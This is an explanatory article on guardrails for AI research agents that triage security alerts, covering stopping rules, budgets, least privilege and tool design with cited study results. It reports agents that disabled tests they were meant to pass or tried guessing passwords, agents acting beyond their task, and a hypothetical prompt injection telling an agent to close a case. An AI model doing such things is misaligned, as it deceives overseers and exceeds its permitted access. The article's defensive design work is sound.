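# Guardrails and structure for AI research agents in security analysis

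## How a research loop works and where it fails in security analysis

A deep-research agent is a program built around a large language model. It searches for material, reads what it finds, uses that to guide further searches, and then writes a report with conclusions. The first commercial versions searched the open web for people comparing products or surveying a market. Security teams now build the same kind of agent to answer questions such as whether a warning from a monitoring system indicates a real attack. Errors are more serious there, because a wrong all-clear can leave an intruder inside a network with nobody looking for them. Designers therefore surround the agent with guardrails, which are limits or checks that ordinary software applies outside the model's own reasoning, such as a fixed list of databases the agent can query. Instructions in the prompt, the text that gives the model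 its task, are not guardrails in this sense.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. When it needs information, it writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to search, fetch, query or run something. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model then writes another tool call or stops, and this cycle is the agent loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, uses the loop to distinguish an agent from a bare language model, which takes one prompt and returns one response.

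Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce the loop to three tools: search, fetch and stop. A search takes a query and returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. A fetch takes one address and returns the full text of the page. Stop ends the gathering. At step $t$ the model chooses its next action from the history $h_t = (q, o_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})$, that is, the question $q$, everything it has observed so far and the actions it has already taken. The material it collects forms an evidence pool $D = \{d_1, \ldots, d_n\}$, and the report $r$ is a function of the question and the pool:

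$$r = f(q, D)$$

A security agent may search the organisation's own logs instead of the web. Most organisations collect these in a SIEM (security information and event management system), where a fetch returns a full log entry instead of a web page. The loop is otherwise the same, and it can be long. One of the models that Yu and colleagues ran averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task, depending on the question set.

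Yu and colleagues write the function as $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training. The formula describes an ideal, because those parameters hold a great deal of general knowledge, and a sentence in $r$ can come from them without support from anything in $D$. Yu and colleagues judge a report by how well it is grounded in $D$, how consistent it is across the sources in $D$, and how completely it addresses $q$. A report could do well on all three and still be wrong if $D$ lacks the one log entry that would have changed the answer.

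### From ReAct to deep research

The practice of alternating reasoning with tool use goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). Before that, researchers mostly had models either reason step by step from memory or issue actions without writing down any reasoning. In ReAct, the model writes a thought, which changes nothing in the outside world but becomes part of the text it reads next. The model then writes an action, and the software returns an observation. For questions of fact, *ReAct* gave the model a deliberately crude interface to Wikipedia with three actions. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted the answer. In one variant, if the model had no answer after seven steps (five for a second set of questions), the system fell back on answers from memory.

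ReAct's measured gains were modest. On Fever, a test in which the model must check claims against Wikipedia, it reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for reasoning from memory. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles, it did slightly worse, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In a hand count of failed HotpotQA answers, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model worked from memory and none of the sampled failures under ReAct. Reasoning errors, including getting stuck repeating the same step, made up 47% of ReAct's failures, and another 23% followed searches that returned nothing useful. The loop had made the model depend on its searches, and the model recovered badly when they failed.

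*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the original account of why ReAct works. It attributes ReAct's performance in sequential decision tasks, such as a text-based household game, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and finds that trivial changes to those examples disrupt that performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a way of making models plan better. It applies less to the loop as a way of bringing outside text to a model, and even less to newer systems whose makers train the behaviour instead of demonstrating it in a prompt.

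OpenAI's deep research, the product that made the form common, belongs to that newer kind. *Introducing deep research*, OpenAI's launch post of 2 February 2025, describes a version of the company's o3 model trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for success) on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks. The agent worked for 5 to 30 minutes and returned a report with citations. In the post, OpenAI also acknowledged three weaknesses that would worry a security analyst: the agent sometimes made up facts, could have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

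According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, users of the current product can edit a research plan before the work starts. The agent then searches the web, uploaded files and connected apps, using only read actions in the apps. Google's agents also combine the open web with a customer's private data, and developers can turn web access off entirely (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026, *Deep Research Max*).

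### Three security tasks and their evidence

Nie and colleagues find language-model agents working on many security problems, from detecting flaws in code to reverse engineering. Three tasks closely resemble deep research because each ends in a written conclusion drawn from gathered evidence.

Alert triage means deciding whether to dismiss an automatic security alert or escalate it to an analyst. Detection rules flag patterns that look suspicious, but most of what they catch is legitimate activity, so somebody has to check the local circumstances of each alert. The two errors are not equally serious. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an unnecessary escalation uses up an analyst's time, while a dismissed alert may never be looked at again. Each of the five common agent designs tested in the paper missed at least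 40.4% of the attack-related alerts.

An incident investigation starts when there is good reason to think something happened. The investigator has to establish what the intruder did, in what order, on which machines and accounts, and whether they still have access. This means joining records from systems that were never designed to fit together, such as mail servers, laptops and cloud services. Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, warns that errors carry over from one step to the next, as when an early wrong hypothesis leads to a badly chosen query whose poor result then seems to confirm the hypothesis.

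A threat-intelligence report describes a group of attackers, a campaign or a newly discovered weakness. It usually lists indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that defenders can search for in their own logs. Of the three tasks, this one is the most like ordinary web research. An agent can extract the indicators from a published article and look each one up in an outside database, which is better than relying on the model's memory.

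The evidence in all three is harder to work with than the open web is for a market survey, partly because it is incomplete. Organisations keep logs for a limited time and do not record everything, and an intruder may have deleted some of what they did record. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence of innocence. It can also come from a mistake in the query, such as a misspelt user name or the wrong time zone.

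Some of the evidence is also confidential. Logs contain employees' names, the layout of the internal network and sometimes the text of private mail. An agent with access to both the logs and the web can leak this material just by entering an internal machine name into a public search engine. Opening a suspicious link can also reveal information. If the attacker made a separate link for each target, he can tell from a visit that somebody is examining that particular mail.

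Attackers write some of the evidence in a security investigation. The sender of a fraudulent email wrote its text and probably the page it links to. Attackers also choose file names, domain registration details, and the string that identifies a browser to a server, which ends up in the server's logs. Someone researching washing machines will also find biased sources, but those sources were not written to mislead one particular investigation.

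### The sign-in case

An invented example combines these difficulties. At 09:02 an employee clicks a link in an email. At 09:14 someone signs in to her account from an IP address new to the account. The agent must decide whether the account was taken over. Its verdict, meaning the report's answer to that question, can be to escalate, dismiss, or call the case undetermined.

Two explanations fit these facts equally well. The link may have opened a copy of the company's sign-in page, where the employee typed her password, and a stranger used it twelve minutes later. Or the link may have been harmless, and the employee left her desk and signed in again on her phone, which had a new IP address from the mobile network. The agent can't tell which explanation is right from the two times alone. It might be able to tell from the account's activity after 09:14 or from a record of the page behind the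 link, if the company has such records and the agent looks for them.

### Four failures and their guardrails

Suppose the agent finds that the employee travels often and has signed in from unfamiliar addresses before, then recommends dismissing the alert. It has stopped searching too soon, because a frequent traveller's password can still be stolen. Yu and colleagues counted this failure in two models using the same two tools, search and fetch. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, stopped prematurely on 75 of 100 tasks in one set of web questions and on 20 of 100 in another. MiroThinker-30B, a model with openly available weights, did so on 1 and 4 tasks respectively. Another language model assigned these labels, so the exact counts may be off, but labelling error could hardly explain a gap of 75 to 1.

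On the first of those question sets, GPT-5-mini answered 41 of the 100 questions correctly, but only 19 of its searches were free of error, so at least 22 right answers came from faulty searches. Such luck would be hard to notice in alert triage, because most alerts are harmless and an agent that dismisses nearly everything after a single query will usually be right. The guardrail is a stopping rule, enforced by software, that defines when the search ends. In the sign-in case, the software could prevent the agent from stopping until it has queried the account's activity after 09:14.

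An agent can also act outside its task. If it concludes that an attacker has the account, it might reset the password or block the new address, which could be sensible but which nobody asked for. If the harmless explanation is correct, the employee loses access in the middle of her working day. If there is an intruder, he learns that the company has noticed him. Yu and colleagues observed a related but milder failure, which they call goal drift, in 51 of 100 reports from the research system Open Deep Research. The text of those reports had strayed from the user's original request. Such drift spoils a report, and in an agent that can change accounts it could also do damage outside the report.

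A short list of permitted tools addresses this failure. Vinay describes systems in which each tool accepts only requests of a declared type, and software checks and records every request. A model in such a system cannot switch off a firewall rule if it has no tool for that. Such limits are far from universal. Nie and colleagues conclude from the 100 papers they reviewed that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet bounded their authority.

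The mail could also contain a line addressed to any automated reader, saying that the message belongs to an approved training exercise and that the case should be closed. Hostile text written to make an agent follow it as an instruction is called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) lists it among the product's specific risks and reports that the company trained the model to resist malicious instructions it encounters while searching. This training should make the model obey such text less often, but it doesn't limit the damage when the model does obey. A guardrail can limit that damage by withholding any tool that could send data out or change a record once the agent has read an outsider's text, even if the model tries to use one.

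The last failure occurs in the writing, when the report makes a claim (a statement that can be true or false) that the evidence does not support. For example, it says "the attacker used a stolen password" when the evidence pool holds only a successful sign-in from a new address. The claim may be correct. The model was trained on many accounts of similar attacks and supplied the sentence that usually comes next. Yu and colleagues found content with weak or no grounding in the retrieved sources in 25 of 100 reports from Open Deep Research and 80 of 100 from Step Deep Research. The two systems ran on different models, so the comparison cannot separate the model's influence from that of the software around it, and none of the tasks came from a security team's logs. The corresponding guardrail requires every claim to cite the stored result it rests on. Software can reject a claim without a citation,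 but someone still has to judge whether the result supports the claim.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a limit

A designer could try to prevent all four failures by prompting the model to search thoroughly, change nothing, ignore orders in the evidence, and cite everything. These instructions help, but the model receives them as text in the same stream as the logs and emails it reads, and each new word it writes depends on that whole stream. As the loop goes on, the instructions become a smaller part of the stream. Yu and colleagues explain goal drift this way, with accumulated observations diluting the original task. Slack's *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* reports limited success with refining a prompt and similarly concludes that "prompts are just guidelines".

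This weakness grows with the length of the loop. If a model follows an instruction 99% of the time, and each step is an independent chance to break it, the chance of at least one breach over 50 steps is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. This estimate is crude. It can overstate the risk because most steps give the model no reason to break the instruction, and it can understate the risk because an attacker can try different wordings of an email and send one that works.

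A limit enforced in software does not depend on how a prompt is worded. The program checks each tool call against a list of allowed tools, so a request to reset a password fails if that tool is not on the list, whatever the model's reasons. Real systems often combine software limits with prompt instructions. At Figma, a design software company, the security agents' tools turn every proposed code change into a draft by default, but the system relies on prompts to keep sensitive data out of public chat channels (InfoQ, 2026). If the model misreads its instructions, the code change will still be a draft, but the sensitive data may end up in a public channel.

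Software limits check form far more easily than meaning. Vinay notes that a query can satisfy every rule of its declared format and still be the wrong query for the investigation. In the sign-in case, a program can confirm that the agent searched the account's activity after 09:14. But if the agent read the wrong hour because the logs use another time zone, the program will detect the error only if someone anticipated it and wrote a check for it.

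## Setting the question, the budget and the stopping rule

Software can only enforce limits that somebody has written down. For a research agent, the first limits to write down are the question, the amount of searching allowed, and the conditions for stopping. An agent that decides these during the search can stop at almost any point and call the search complete.

### From a request to sub-questions

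Requests are usually incomplete. "Check this sign-in" doesn't specify which time zone 09:14 is in, how many hours of activity to examine, or what would count as a takeover. In ChatGPT's deep research, users first answer follow-up questions from an intermediate model, which then turns the request and the answers into a more detailed prompt, according to OpenAI's developer documentation. When developers call a research model directly, it "simply starts researching based on the input it receives", so they have to supply the missing details themselves.

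An agent investigating an alert often has nobody to ask clarifying questions, because a detection rule produced the alert. Questioning an analyst about every alert would use up much of the time the agent is supposed to save. A security team can instead answer these questions once for each type of alert and keep the answers in a template.

The next step is to split the question into sub-questions, each small enough for a few records to answer, and to state beforehand what evidence would answer each one. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a market study of elderly people in Japan. One step, collecting official population projections, counts as complete only when the results include the number of people aged 65 and over and their share of the population for four named years, the growth rate between those years, figures from three named institutions,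 and a note wherever those institutions disagree. Someone who knows no demography could check most of these requirements.

Their system writes its outline of sub-questions with no search tools available, because early results can pull the plan towards whatever is easy to find. In the sign-in case, that would be the employee's travel history. Written before any search, the sub-questions could look like this:

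| Sub-question | Evidence that would answer it | What would leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| How did the sign-in succeed? | The log entry for 09:14, with the method used and a device that the company can identify | A correct password and code from an unknown device, since some fake sign-in pages pass both on to the real site |
| Did the link capture a password? | A record of the page behind the link and of what the browser sent to it after 09:02 | A page that has since disappeared, with no stored copy |
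| What did the account do next? | A complete record of mail, file and settings activity in that session | Missing logs, or an empty result from a query that nobody has checked |

Coverage is the share of these sub-questions that the evidence answers, so it is a reliable measure only if the list is good. In *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026), a small model listed the facts an answer would need, using only the question. Agreement between its lists and those of the test's makers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 on one set of questions and only 0.46 on HotpotQA. A larger model would probably do better, but these results still favour a template written by people who know the alert, with the model allowed to add sub-questions but not to remove any.

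### Kinds of budget

A budget is an upper limit on what one run can use. In OpenAI's interface, the `max_tool_calls` parameter limits the total number of tool calls the model can make before it returns a result. The documentation describes it as the primary means of limiting cost and delay. A limit on rounds restricts how often the agent can look at its results and decide what to do next, and one round may contain several calls. Tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, determine most of the bill for the model itself. Security work also needs a separate time limit because an intruder continues the attack while the agent works.

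Money can stand in for some of these. *To Call or Not to Call*, a 2026 paper on when models should use tools, converts a sum of money into calls. With \$10,000 in total, a price of $X$ dollars per call and $n$ calls already made, the number left is $\lfloor (10{,}000 - Xn)/X \rfloor$. At \$100 a call, an agent that has made 40 calls has 60 left. This ignores the model's own tokens. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, add the two costs together, where $c_i$ is the number of calls to tool $i$ and $P_i$ its price:

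$$C = c_{\text{token}} + \sum_i c_i P_i$$

They set their limits in calls all the same, because nobody can predict accurately how many tokens a long search will need.

A security agent's budget should count every attempted call, including those that fail. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) deducts a call only when it succeeds. Under that rule, an agent that kept sending the same malformed query would never use up its calls, and only the token limit would end the run.

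### What fifteen calls cost

Suppose the agent has three rounds of five calls, so at most 15 calls. Its prompt takes 3,000 tokens and each result 4,000. The model retains nothing between one run and the next, so the software has to resend everything the model should take into account. If the agent requests one result at a time, the model runs 16 times, once before each tool call and once more to write the conclusion. By run $k$, counting from zero, it has $k$ results to read. Resending the full history costs

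$$\sum_{k=0}^{15} (3{,}000 + 4{,}000k) = 48{,}000 + 480{,}000 = 528{,}000$$

input tokens. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of calls, and at 30 calls the total would be 1,953,000.

The software can instead keep only the newest result in full and replace each older one with a 500-token summary. The total is then

$$16 \times 3{,}000 + 15 \times 4{,}000 + 500\sum_{k=1}^{15}(k-1) = 160{,}500$$

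or about 70% less. Neither figure includes the text the model writes. If separate model calls produce the 14 summaries, they read another 56,000 tokens, which still leaves the total well under half of the original.

The saving in money can be smaller because, as Liu and colleagues point out, providers charge less for text that a model has just read and the software resends unchanged. If such text cost a tenth of the normal price, the full history would cost as much as 109,500 new tokens and the summaries about 79,000. Requesting all five results of a round at once also saves. The model then runs only four times and reads 132,000 tokens with every result in full, but it can't use one result to choose the next query in that round.

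Summaries are risky in security work because a log extract cut to an eighth of its length loses most of its lines, possibly including the one that mattered. The software should keep the originals where the agent can fetch them again.

### Telling the agent what is left

A larger budget doesn't guarantee a more thorough search. Liu and colleagues tested a ReAct agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro on a set of hard web questions. When they raised its limit from 30 to 100 calls per tool, it still made only about 14 searches per question, and accuracy rose from 10.5% to 12.6%. The agent had no count of its remaining calls, and it often stopped because it judged that it had an answer or was stuck. When they added a short note after each result giving the number of calls used and remaining, accuracy was 12.8% with a limit of 10. Their full system, which also plans around the remaining budget and checks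 proposed answers, reached 24.6% with a limit of 100.

Training can also teach a model to divide up whatever budget the prompt states, as *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) aims to do. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (Fang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and has a separate controller choose whether to search, split the question further, or answer. The controller estimates the value of each action, divides it by the amount of budget it would use, and picks the action with the highest score. It can also block premature answers and require a minimum amount of searching. The value estimates come from fixed rules, and nobody has set those rules for alert triage.

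### When the budget runs out

The simplest response is to abort the run and return nothing. That is safe only if somebody sees the aborted case. If the alert stays in a list of handled items, aborting has the same effect as dismissing it.

The software can also take away the search tools and make the agent answer from what it has. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions about Wikipedia articles, using a deliberately broken search tool. When forced to answer after five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, got 114 of 284 questions right. Left alone, it answered only one of them. But because the tool was broken, most of those answers must have come from the model's training data, which can't include who signed in to a particular company's mail this morning. An agent forced to reach a conclusion in security analysis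 must therefore be allowed to answer "undetermined".

The remaining option is to hand the case to a person, which works better when the agent can do it before the budget is gone. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and then sabotaged the environment, for example by making the source files read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agents gathered enough evidence to show this in 98.6% of runs, but in a third they carried on until the budget ran out. Some agents tried to guess passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass.

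Giving the agents a tool for escalating to a person cut budget exhaustion from 34.0% to 6.7%. It also led to some premature handovers, and one model rarely used the tool. The escalation tickets nearly always named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress. An analyst who receives one of these incomplete tickets has to repeat some of the work, so the ticket form should require a list of open sub-questions.

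### Comparing stopping rules

A fixed limit guarantees that the search ends, although Slack chose not to limit rounds for its own agents. Because the limit doesn't depend on the evidence, it can stop a search one query before the answer or allow ten more queries after the answer has been found.

The problem with letting the model decide when to stop is that, as Zhang and colleagues found, models judge a tool's results well but don't act on those judgements. Every model whose judgements they recorded labelled the broken tool's results useless at least 97% of the time. Yet after five such results in a row, five of the seven models stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Stating the budget made the smaller models answer, but mostly on the last permitted action. When the limit rose from eight actions to sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth and were no more accurate. This fits with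 Liu and colleagues' finding that a visible budget encourages an agent to keep searching, which helps when the search engine works but wastes calls when it is broken.

Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly, and two of the four openly available models did not follow it. Zhang and colleagues then enforced the rule in software, so that after five useless results in a row the model could only answer. Success rates rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points, averaged over six patterns of tool failure, for those four models and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5, the strongest model in the test, partly followed the evidence unprompted, but it still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. The threshold of five suited tools that recovered after at most three failures, so a real log system would need its own threshold.

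A run of useless results is a reason to give up on a source, but it doesn't show that the question has been answered. To establish that, the software has to test each sub-question, as HALT does. After every search, a small model compares the new text with each fact on the list and marks the fact as matched, partly matched or absent. HALT stops searching only when every fact has a match.

Roh and Han applied this test to an agent that normally chose when to stop. It had stopped with at least one fact unmatched on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the question set. When they made it continue on the 511 HotpotQA questions where this happened, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. For a smaller agent that tended to search too long, the same test cut searching on HotpotQA by 45%, while accuracy fell from 30.6% to 29.7%. Both results used the test makers' own lists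 of facts. Even when forced to keep searching, the agent never matched every fact on 43% of the 511 questions, so a test like this always needs a budget as well.

*When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) applies a stricter test, in which the agent must name the stored result behind each part of its answer and an ordinary program recomputes the value. Starting from incomplete evidence, agents under this rule stopped without support in 0 of 66 runs, against 40 of 66 under an existing controller. They completed about as many tasks but used about 4,650 more tokens per run. The tasks were invented database problems, such as totals and rankings, whose answers a program can recompute. Whether a web page was built to steal passwords can't be checked this way, so a person or another model still has to judge sub-questions like that.

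Some systems stop when searches no longer find anything new. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) makes this the essential condition for stopping, but if parts of the question remain uncovered, its controller gives changing the search priority over ending it. *RIVO* (2026) likewise separates the decision about whether the evidence is sufficient from the decision about whether the current direction is still productive, and a single failed call doesn't justify changing direction. The distinction matters when searching logs. Ten searches under a misspelt user name will find nothing new, and the right response is to correct the name.

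### The "Don't Stop Early" system

Choubey and colleagues, at Salesforce, built their system around sufficiency. Its main task was to prepare briefings for sales staff from public sources and internal company records. After writing the outline, the system checks it for missing or ambiguous questions. A planner then turns the outline into a directed acyclic graph, a set of steps connected by arrows that show which steps need the output of others, with no loops. In their example, one step identifies a customer's data problems while another lists a product's features, and a later step waits for both before matching features to problems.

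Steps that don't depend on each other run at the same time, and each agent sees only the outputs its own step needs. When a batch finishes, the system compares the results with the outline and can add or change steps. It does this a fixed number of times and then freezes the plan. Each agent writes its own sufficiency criteria before it starts and keeps searching until it judges that it has met them.

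The first evaluation used ten customer accounts and a checklist of 124 questions, most of which three experienced sales staff had unanimously judged relevant. The measure was the share of questions on which a briefing scored at least 4 out of 5. With public web search only, the system running on GPT-4.1 reached 71.9%, against 60.0% for Google's deep research product and 59.7% for OpenAI's. With internal records added, it reached 82.1%, while two open-source systems with the same tools reached 57.6% and 54.8%. The newer GPT-5.1 did worse in the same system, at 72.6%, which Choubey and colleagues attribute to its adding material beyond what the briefing template required.

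On DeepResearch Bench, a public test graded by a language model, the advantage was much smaller. With GPT-5.1, the system scored 53.4, compared with 52.4 for the next-best research system and 51.5 for GPT-5.1 with plain web search. With the weaker GPT-4.1, the same design raised the score from 29.3 to 47.0. The design seems to mainly benefit models that organise searches poorly on their own.

The ablations, in which Choubey and colleagues removed parts of the system, bear most directly on stopping:

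| Version | Questions scoring at least 4 | Tool calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.1% | 417 | 47 |
| Without the dependency graph | 76.4% | 480 | 222 |
| Without the agents' sufficiency criteria | 73.7% | 288 | 43 |
| Without the check of the outline | 70.8% | 281 | 42 |
| Without the outline | 67.3% | 255 | 40 |

Choubey and colleagues say that removing the sufficiency criteria caused the largest loss. That is true only if the version without an outline check and the version without an outline also lacked the criteria, which their wording suggests but doesn't state. Either way, agents without the criteria made far fewer calls and produced thinner reports, which is consistent with stopping too early.

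The experiment can't separate the effect of better stopping from that of more searching, because the full system made 45% more calls than the version without criteria, and no version without criteria made as many calls as the full system. Ten accounts is also a small sample. For security work, the main weakness is that each agent sets its own criteria and then decides whether it has met them. A team can remove that weakness by putting the criteria in the alert template and having something other than the searching agent check whether they have been met.

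### Allowing the search to fail

Continuing until the evidence is sufficient assumes that sufficient evidence exists. Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, describe a system that can also declare failure. It turns each retrieved document into a short record with four fields,

$$\text{SRU} = (r, s, e, c)$$

where $r$ labels the document supportive, contextual or irrelevant, $s$ summarises it, $e$ is the extracted passage that bears on the question, and $c$ is the model's confidence in the label. Irrelevant documents stay in the pool as a record of where searching has already failed. After each round, the model looks for gaps, conflicts between sources, and directions that have proved useless, and uses all of these to write the next query.

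At every round, the model checks whether the evidence supports a coherent answer, and if so it stops and answers. If gaps remain after the maximum number of rounds, it makes a final assessment. The system labels the question unanswerable when key parts still lack support, new documents are mostly irrelevant, and the same directions keep failing.

The system scored 0.613 on HotpotQA on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.503 for the best competing method, and adding a sixth round to its usual five brought no improvement. These results don't show that the termination strategy works. The ablations remove the structured records and the irrelevant documents but never the stopping rule, and the evaluation doesn't report how often the system declared failure or whether it was right to. The same model also gathers the evidence and decides when to stop, an arrangement that performed badly in Zhang and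 colleagues' tests. An alert-triage system can still borrow the separate outcome for failure, because without it every search that runs out of rounds has to end in escalate or dismiss.

### Stopping too early and searching too long

Agents often stop searching too early. *DoGBench* (2026), a study of agents that write documentation, cites an earlier finding that in 76.5% of runs, search agents answered before they had sufficient evidence. It also cites work in which models looked more for examples that confirmed their first guess than for ones that might disprove it. An outside check can counter this. In one run described in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026), a control loop rejected a report that looked finished and sent the agent back to try combinations it had skipped. The agent still kept its original baseline, so the extra searching hadn't led it to invent a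 discovery.

Longer searches create more chances to find something that only seems to fit. Suppose one query in twenty about an innocent account returns something that looks suspicious, such as a large download or a midnight sign-in. The chance that at least one of 15 queries does so is $1 - 0.95^{15}$, or about 54%. An agent that began with the harmless explanation will find details that seem to support it just as easily. Writing the evidence statements first helps prevent both errors, because a midnight sign-in last month doesn't answer any of the three sub-questions.

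*DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents with misleading sources, defines precisely when evidence settles a question. Let $\Omega$ be the set of possible states of affairs, $K(H_t)$ the true facts that the search has exposed so far, and $g$ the function that reads off the answer from a state of affairs. The answers still possible are

$$\mathcal{A}(H_t) = \{\, g(\omega) : \omega \in \Omega,\ \omega \models K(H_t) \,\}$$

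and the evidence settles the question when only one remains. The employee's travel history leaves both explanations of the sign-in standing. In practice the agent doesn't know which records are true and can't list every possibility, but it can still ask of each result which explanation it rules out.

For the sign-in case, the team can write a stopping rule that treats the two errors differently. The software accepts "escalate" as soon as one sub-question has strong evidence of an intruder, for example if the new session set up forwarding of the employee's mail to an outside address. It accepts "dismiss" only when all three sub-questions have met their evidence statements and their answers agree. If the agent uses all 15 calls first, the verdict is "undetermined" and the case goes to an analyst with a list of the open sub-questions.

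The calls also have an order. In the first round, the agent can investigate both how the sign-in succeeded and whether the link captured a password, because neither answer depends on the other. The log entry for 09:14 should identify the session, which the agent needs in the second round to separate the session's activity from what the employee was doing on her laptop. The agent uses the third round to fill any remaining gaps.

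The rule can leave analysts with many harmless alerts marked undetermined, because the question about the link will often stay open if the company keeps no record of the pages its employees visit. The team could relax the rule for dismissal or start keeping those records. Relaxing the rule is cheaper, but it would let the agent dismiss alerts when nobody knows whether the page stole a password.

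## Limiting the agent's tools and permissions

The three sub-questions in the sign-in case require the agent to read sign-in logs, browsing records and mailbox activity. The agent can answer them with access to one employee's records for one morning, so it doesn't need access to every employee's. Security engineers use the term "least privilege" for giving a person or program only the access that the task requires. This limits the damage when the agent's judgement is wrong, though it doesn't improve that judgement.

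### Least privilege for a research agent

An investigating agent needs to read records but never to change them. The safest place to enforce this is the database account that the agent's software uses, because the database will then reject a change even if an earlier check on the query missed it. Closing an alert or editing a ticket is also a change, and either could hide a case from analysts before anyone reads the report. Read access should be limited too. For example, to find out whether a session set up mail forwarding, the agent needs the mailbox's settings but not its messages.

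A credential is the password, key or token with which a program proves its identity to another system. A team can issue a new one for each run, valid for one hour and only for one employee's records, so a copy left in a log file soon becomes useless. The credential never has to be in the model's input, because the software that carries out tool calls can attach it after the model writes its request. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside organisations that run cyber tests on its unreleased models to keep keys outside the test environment. The company also reduced the number of its own accounts with permanent access to customer data.

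A firewall can apply the same principle to network access by blocking every outgoing connection except those to listed addresses. For alert triage the list can be very short, since most of the evidence is inside the company. Each outside database needs some thought before it is listed, because even a lookup can reveal what the company is investigating. The agent also must not be able to edit the list, or the model could add a site just by describing it as trustworthy.

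Suspicious attachments need a separate machine, usually a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with no company credentials and no route to the internal network. Software opens the file there and gives the agent a short report on the programs the file started and the addresses it tried to contact. The team deletes the virtual machine after each file.

People can misconfigure any of these limits. In several cases in 2026, agents under security evaluation reached real systems, and Anthropic later acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. In a September follow-up, Anthropic called secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise warns against relying solely on sandboxing, which means running a model in a closed-off environment.

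A research agent's limits should overlap. If the check on a query fails, a read-only database account should still stop the query from changing data. If a file on the isolated machine starts a program, the firewall should still block the program's connections.

### Three designs for a tool

Within these limits, a designer still has to decide how much of each request the model writes.

| Design | What the model writes | Reach | Main risk |
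|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed query with parameters | Values, such as an account name and a time | Questions that somebody foresaw | The query that would settle the case may not exist |
| Free-form query, checked before it runs | The whole query | Any question that the permitted data can answer | The checks may miss a harmful query |
| General code execution | A program | Anything the machine and its network allow | The program may do things that nobody thought to forbid |

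*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) combines the first two designs. Its main data source is Suricata, a program that inspects network traffic and raises an alert when it recognises a known pattern. Before the model does anything, the software runs an overview query that counts the events and lists the most frequent alert types and addresses.

The model can then choose from four prepared queries, which rank the alert types, the addresses that trigger the most alerts, the addresses they target, and the web paths involved. The model can also filter the alert messages by a pattern and write one query of its own in SQL, the standard database language. It must always include a keyword search of the plain-text logs, such as the record of logins.

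The software accepts the custom SQL only if it is a single SELECT (the command that reads data) on the Suricata table and contains no command that would change anything. It limits every query to the time window under investigation and to five rows. It also passes values such as times separately from the query text, so they can't be run as commands.

The row limit keeps results short, but it can hide evidence. One custom query in the paper requests raw records in chronological order. Under the limit, it would return only the five earliest, which would probably miss an attack in the twentieth minute. The keyword search is less likely to hide evidence because it reports the number of matching lines along with samples. One summary in the paper mentions 286 failed logins, a count that could not have come from a five-row sample.

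A list of forbidden words is a weak check. It can reject a harmless search for the word "delete" in a log message, yet miss a function that reads a file from disk, which some databases allow inside an ordinary SELECT. A rule that limits queries to a single table helps only if the software parses each query and checks every table and function in it.

To test the workflow, Eilertsen and colleagues took two half-hour extracts from a public collection of logs, one covering an attack on a web server and the other a quiet period on the same server. They invented the alert, which read only "Suspicious behaviour". Four small models each worked through both extracts 100 times. In each run, one model call chose the queries, a second summarised the results, and a third gave a verdict or sent the case back for one more round.

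| Model | Attack: "malicious" | Attack: "benign" | Quiet period: "benign" | Quiet period: "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 94% | 0% | 89% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81% | 4% | 52% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 30B | 95% | 3% | 85% | 14% |

In a baseline version, the models got only the alert and the overview, and none recognised the attack in any of the 400 runs. The verdict was "uncertain" in 264 runs and "benign" in 136. With the queries, 370 of the 400 runs on the attack reached the right verdict and 7 dismissed it. On the quiet period, 2 of 400 runs raised a false alarm.

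GPT-5-mini never missed the attack, but it never cleared the quiet period either, even though it requested a second round in 98 of those 100 runs. An analyst would still have had to check every alert it handled, so using it would have saved little work.

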